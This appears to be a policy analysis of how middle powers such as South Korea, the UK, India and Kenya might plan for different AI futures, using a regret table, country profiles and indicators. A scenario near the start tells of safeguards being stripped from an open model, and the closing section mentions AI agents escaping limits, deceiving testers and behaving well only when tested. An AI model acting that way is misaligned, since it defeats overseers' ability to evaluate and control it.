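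*The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, bases its scenarios on how fast AI progresses and how far its development is concentrated in one actor's hands. It treats loss of control as a major concern, though not as an axis. One of its stories shows how a small frontier premium can be dangerous. A company publishes a powerful open-weight model with safeguards, a research group removes them without weakening the model, and hackers use copies to attack shops and local governments. The United States, the EU and China then ban the publication of large open models. Countries that relied on such models would suffer the attacks and be unable to fall back on future ones. The story's forecast that progress would flatten by late 2026 was wrong, but the same events could follow from fast progress.

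### A regret table

A government can choose a policy without agreed probabilities by comparing regrets. A policy's regret in a given future is the best score any policy could achieve there minus its own score. A cautious government picks the policy whose largest regret across the futures is smallest.

The table uses invented scores out of ten, with regrets in brackets. The catastrophe column describes a world in which AI will cause a disaster unless someone stops it.

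| Policy | Dominance | Automation | Catastrophe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid adoption | 3 (4) | 9 (0) | 1 (7) | 7 |
| Holding a chokepoint | 6 (1) | 7 (2) | 2 (6) | 6 |
| Restraint coalition | 7 (0) | 4 (5) | 8 (0) | 5 |

The coalition does best. It scores well in the dominance future too, because an agreement that stops a race to superintelligence prevents anyone from winning it. A country could combine rapid adoption with a chokepoint and score perhaps 6, 9 and 2, but its largest regret would still be 6.

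The result depends heavily on the coalition's score of 8 in the catastrophe future. If the coalition failed there and scored 1, the best available score would fall to 2. The largest regrets would then be 4 for adoption, 2 for the chokepoint and 5 for the coalition, so the chokepoint would do best. With the other scores unchanged, the coalition does best only if it scores more than 7 in the catastrophe future.

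Regrets ignore how likely each future is. Let *c* be the probability of the catastrophe future and *r* the chance that the coalition would work in it. If the other two futures are equally likely, the coalition has a higher expected score than the chokepoint when

5.5(1 − c) + c(1 + 7r) > 6.5(1 − c) + 2c

which simplifies to

c × r > 1/7

A government that thinks the catastrophe future is 30% likely should therefore prefer the coalition if it thinks the coalition has at least a 48% chance of working. If it puts the likelihood of catastrophe below 14%, it should prefer the chokepoint even if the coalition were certain to work. Two governments with identical economies could reasonably choose different policies because one trusts its potential partners more.

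The threshold falls if a catastrophe is much worse than the scale's lowest score. If an unprevented catastrophe scores −50 under every policy, a government that thinks a catastrophe is 10% likely should prefer the coalition when the coalition's chance of success is above about 16%.

For a single country, though, *r* should measure how much its own membership raises the chance of success. South Korea might make a large difference because of its memory chips. A small state may hope the coalition succeeds and still gain more by putting its own effort into adoption.

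Adoption has the highest expected score when a government is fairly confident that the automation future will come. If the government gives automation a 60% chance and the other two futures 20% each, adoption scores 6.2, the chokepoint 5.8 and the coalition 5.4, even if the coalition is sure to work. Many governments pursue adoption, perhaps because they expect the automation future and consider the other two unlikely.

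### Five kinds of country

The scores are invented and don't describe any particular country. A country's possible gains and losses depend on what it sells, who protects it and how well it could cope without foreign AI.

| Kind of country | Dominance future | Automation future | Catastrophe future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-chain producer | Can bargain until the leader replaces its factories | Sells to everyone who builds data centres | Can help slow dangerous development |
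| Nuclear-armed ally | Hard to invade, but can still lose access to AI | Pays for foreign AI, and its weapons don't help | Can test models and mediate, but cannot deter an AI |
| Energy and capital exporter | Useful until the leader has enough power at home | Earns rent and investment income, with few jobs | Its data centres may add to the danger |
| Large service exporter | Has a valuable market but may be kept from catching up | Loses export income but gains cheap expertise | Could give a coalition the population it needs |
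| Poor state with little leverage | Has little to offer either leading state | Few jobs at risk now, but fewer ways to develop | Shares the harm and probably waits longest for help |

**South Korea** produces most of the world's high-bandwidth memory and is spending on several policies at once. In June 2026 its president announced a plan to double output of DRAM, the main type of working memory, within five years and to expand production of high-bandwidth memory, according to Lin's *From K-Semiconductor to AI superpower* (2026). The added supply should discourage rivals from expanding, which would prolong the chokepoint. The government has also proposed spending 21.3 trillion won ($16 billion) on AI and semiconductors in 2027, nearly twice the 2026 amount, according to EconoTimes' *South Korea Plans 21.3 Trillion Won for AI and Chip Projects* (2026).

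Seoul also wants its own advanced model. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) describes a 4.7 trillion won project that would buy 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and try to match the leading Chinese open models. Leicht's joint developer would need about 300 times as many chips, so South Korea is paying for a better fallback. The project is due to start in March 2027, a month after officials choose two finalists in an older national model competition. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that it is unclear how the two programmes will divide the work. A narrower effort to defend critical infrastructure may be easier to justify, because suddenly losing access to foreign models would be most dangerous there. *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026) reports that fear of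 such a loss has sped up work on a Korean system for this purpose.

**The United Kingdom** has nuclear weapons and a close alliance with Washington, but neither guarantees access to AI. It tries to be useful through its AI Security Institute, and its Sovereign AI unit invests in domestic companies. In January 2025 the government promised to increase public research compute 20-fold by 2030. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for more than $500 million, and Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) calls Britain's failure to keep the company a major strategic loss. Since 2022 the government has had the power to block such purchases on national security grounds, but it might hesitate to block an American buyer.

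**The United Arab Emirates** has chosen to align with the United States. This required a concession from the Emirati company G42, which agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. The United States and the Emirates come first in a Carnegie Endowment ranking of data-centre locations (2026), largely because they finish major projects fastest. A one-year delay would cost an American data centre more than a doubling of electricity prices would. But if war slowed Emirati projects by a year and a half, the country would fall to fourth place. The Emirates' position is strongest in an automation future with peace in the Gulf.

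**India** is fifth in the same ranking and would rise to second if it built a year faster. More data centres would bring in foreign money but would not employ the hundreds of thousands of people who could lose office work. India's government has made more than 38,000 AI chips available to local researchers and companies at subsidised prices, and it supports models in Indian languages. These policies prepare the country for an automation future, since cheap local AI could improve farming, schools and clinics even if exports suffer. India has more reason than most countries to keep its options open, because a restraint agreement might end its chance of reaching the frontier.

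**Kenya** has a national strategy for 2025–2030 that gives priority to infrastructure, data and local research, besides drafting an AI law and signing the September call for control of frontier models. It cannot threaten to withhold anything that a leading state urgently needs, so the chokepoint policy in the regret table is not open to it. Of the other two policies, it should support the coalition if the coalition would work and concentrate on adoption if not.

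The Stanford programme notes that charitable organisations have begun to arrange agreements between American AI companies and poorer countries for particular uses. These agreements could give Kenya useful tools even if it had no leverage, but the donor and the company would decide how long the agreements lasted.

### Hedging between the United States and China

A country that doesn't know which of the two leading states will treat it better can hedge by dealing with both. Chatham House distinguishes hedging from three other strategies: specialising in part of the supply chain, aligning with one leading state, and sharing resources with similar countries. It thinks hedging suits countries such as Japan and Singapore, which have the necessary skills and face no immediate threat to their existence.

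Japan has hedged against losing American AI models, but hardly at all against losing American chips. It buys American chips and cloud services and pays for Japanese-language models for government use. It also supports Noetra, a project to build AI for robots and factories, in which 44 companies and organisations have invested. But Brookings points out that Noetra plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so Washington could still restrict its growth.

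Hedging also depends on how easily a country can change course. Tran compares South Korea, whose chip factories are expensive and fixed in place, with Singapore, whose strengths lie in data networks, software and trusted standards. Singapore can work with American companies on one project and Chinese ones on another, and end either arrangement fairly easily. More than half of South Korea's chip exports went to China in 2024, while its security depends on the United States, so it has tried to delay choosing between them. After Washington restricted exports of chip equipment to China in 2022, Seoul obtained exemptions for Korean factories there. The exemptions gave the companies about three years to adjust before Washington withdrew them, but they didn't remove South Korea's dependence on both countries.

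India hedges through diplomacy. It works with the United States, Japan and Australia on technology and also speaks for developing countries. Tran argues that India used its 2023 presidency of the G20 to shift discussion of AI from security towards development. This diplomacy gives India influence over the wording of agreements, but there is little evidence that it has changed what American or Chinese developers build.

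In Africa, companies do much of the hedging themselves. A software company in Nairobi can use both American and Chinese models without Kenya's government choosing a side, as long as both remain legal and affordable. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) says African developers choose models on the practical grounds of cost, access and control. Munga thinks Washington has concentrated on reaching the frontier and neglected the contest over adoption.

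Washington may make hedging harder. Pax Silica is an American-led initiative on AI supply chains with 24 signatories. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, which Reuters reported in August 2026, saying that countries cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. The immediate target is China's World AI Cooperation Organisation, which began in July with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan has joined both. Reuters could not establish whether the State Department would send the letter, but the wording is broad enough to cover a group of middle powers with no connection to China.

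### What experts expect by 2035

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked foreign policy experts how AI would affect the balance of power by 2035. It received 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June 2026. Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that 46% expected two or three actors to control frontier AI, while 54% expected dozens to be able to build it. Only 10% gave an answer near the middle of the scale. A government that planned for the average answer would therefore be planning for a future that few of these experts expect.

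The respondents agreed more about governance. More than 80% expected countries' rules to be more fragmented than coherent, and only 5% thought domestic institutions were keeping pace with AI. Slightly more than half expected the economic gains to go mainly to a few people in the most developed countries. The respondents thought a binding global agreement would most likely begin with a deal between the United States and China, which is discouraging for a coalition that hopes to start without those two countries.

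Certain events would change their minds:

- More than 60% thought that a government takeover of a frontier developer, or a serious accident, would concentrate AI in fewer hands.
- More than 65% thought that a major open model, or a group of developing countries that pooled their compute, would spread it.
- More than 70% thought that an accident or a binding treaty would make governance more coherent.
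- But 43% thought that a treaty would also concentrate AI capabilities, perhaps because they had nuclear arms control in mind.

The sample is a poor guide to world opinion. Among respondents who gave their details, 84% were in North America and 41% were at least 65 years old. Sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America, and South and Southeast Asia each accounted for less than 1%, probably one or two people.

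Only 32% of the oldest age group expected concentration, compared with 61% of those aged 35 to 49 and 53% of those aged 50 to 64. Among the 129 people in the two younger groups, about 57% expected concentration, so the overall majority expecting diffusion depends on the oldest respondents. The survey closed only four days after the June order, and many people had probably answered before it.

The survey is more relevant to the coalition's chances than to the probability of catastrophe. Experts who expect fragmented rules would presumably give *r* a low value today, but many would raise it after an accident.

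### Signs that a government can watch

The Stanford programme lists the choice of indicators as an open research question, so any thresholds are matters of judgement. The frontier premium is the easiest variable to measure. Every few months, a government could give its own tasks to the best open-weight model and the best closed one, and record the differences in errors and cost. The results would be more useful to a tax office or a hospital than a general benchmark. A growing difference on important tasks would point towards Tiered Access or Chokepoint World. So would Chinese developers deciding to stop publishing their models, or developers using their own models for longer before releasing them.

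The most useful evidence about the speed of AI progress comes from independent access to developers' internal data, as in METR's assessment of Anthropic. Governments should take the dominance and catastrophe futures more seriously if the pace doubles again within a year and AI systems take over most research tasks. Those futures would seem further off if progress slowed even though developers had plenty of chips and money.

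AI Frontiers suggests watching whether AI gives its greatest advantage in war or in the economy. If the advantage is mainly military, the leading states can keep their best systems to themselves. If it is mainly economic, they benefit only when companies use AI widely, and they have a reason to share it with allies. Signs that a dominance future is coming would include a government taking over an AI developer, the best models being used mainly by armed forces and intelligence agencies, and access rules based on nationality. Rapid progress by the United States in making its own memory chips or lithography machines would be a sign that suppliers were losing their leverage.

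The automation future should be visible in ordinary economic statistics. India and the Philippines could track how many new graduates outsourcing companies hire, how large their renewed contracts are and how much income they bring in. Other countries could check whether their companies pay more for foreign AI than displaced workers earn in new jobs.

The warning signs of catastrophe are the least reliable. More incidents of AI agents escaping their limits or deceiving their testers would be alarming, though better monitoring could also increase the count. A year with few incidents would be little reassurance if AI systems could recognise tests and behave well during them. Governments also cannot tell from fast progress alone whether they face dominance or catastrophe, because both begin with it.

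A government can adjust its taxes and training programmes as evidence of automation comes in. It may not be able to adjust after a loss of control over AI, so it should negotiate its part in any restraint agreement while the evidence is still unclear. It can also decide in advance what would make it act. South Korea, for example, could agree privately with Japan and the Netherlands on which finding by independent testers would lead all three to restrict exports, so that they would not have to start negotiating during a crisis.
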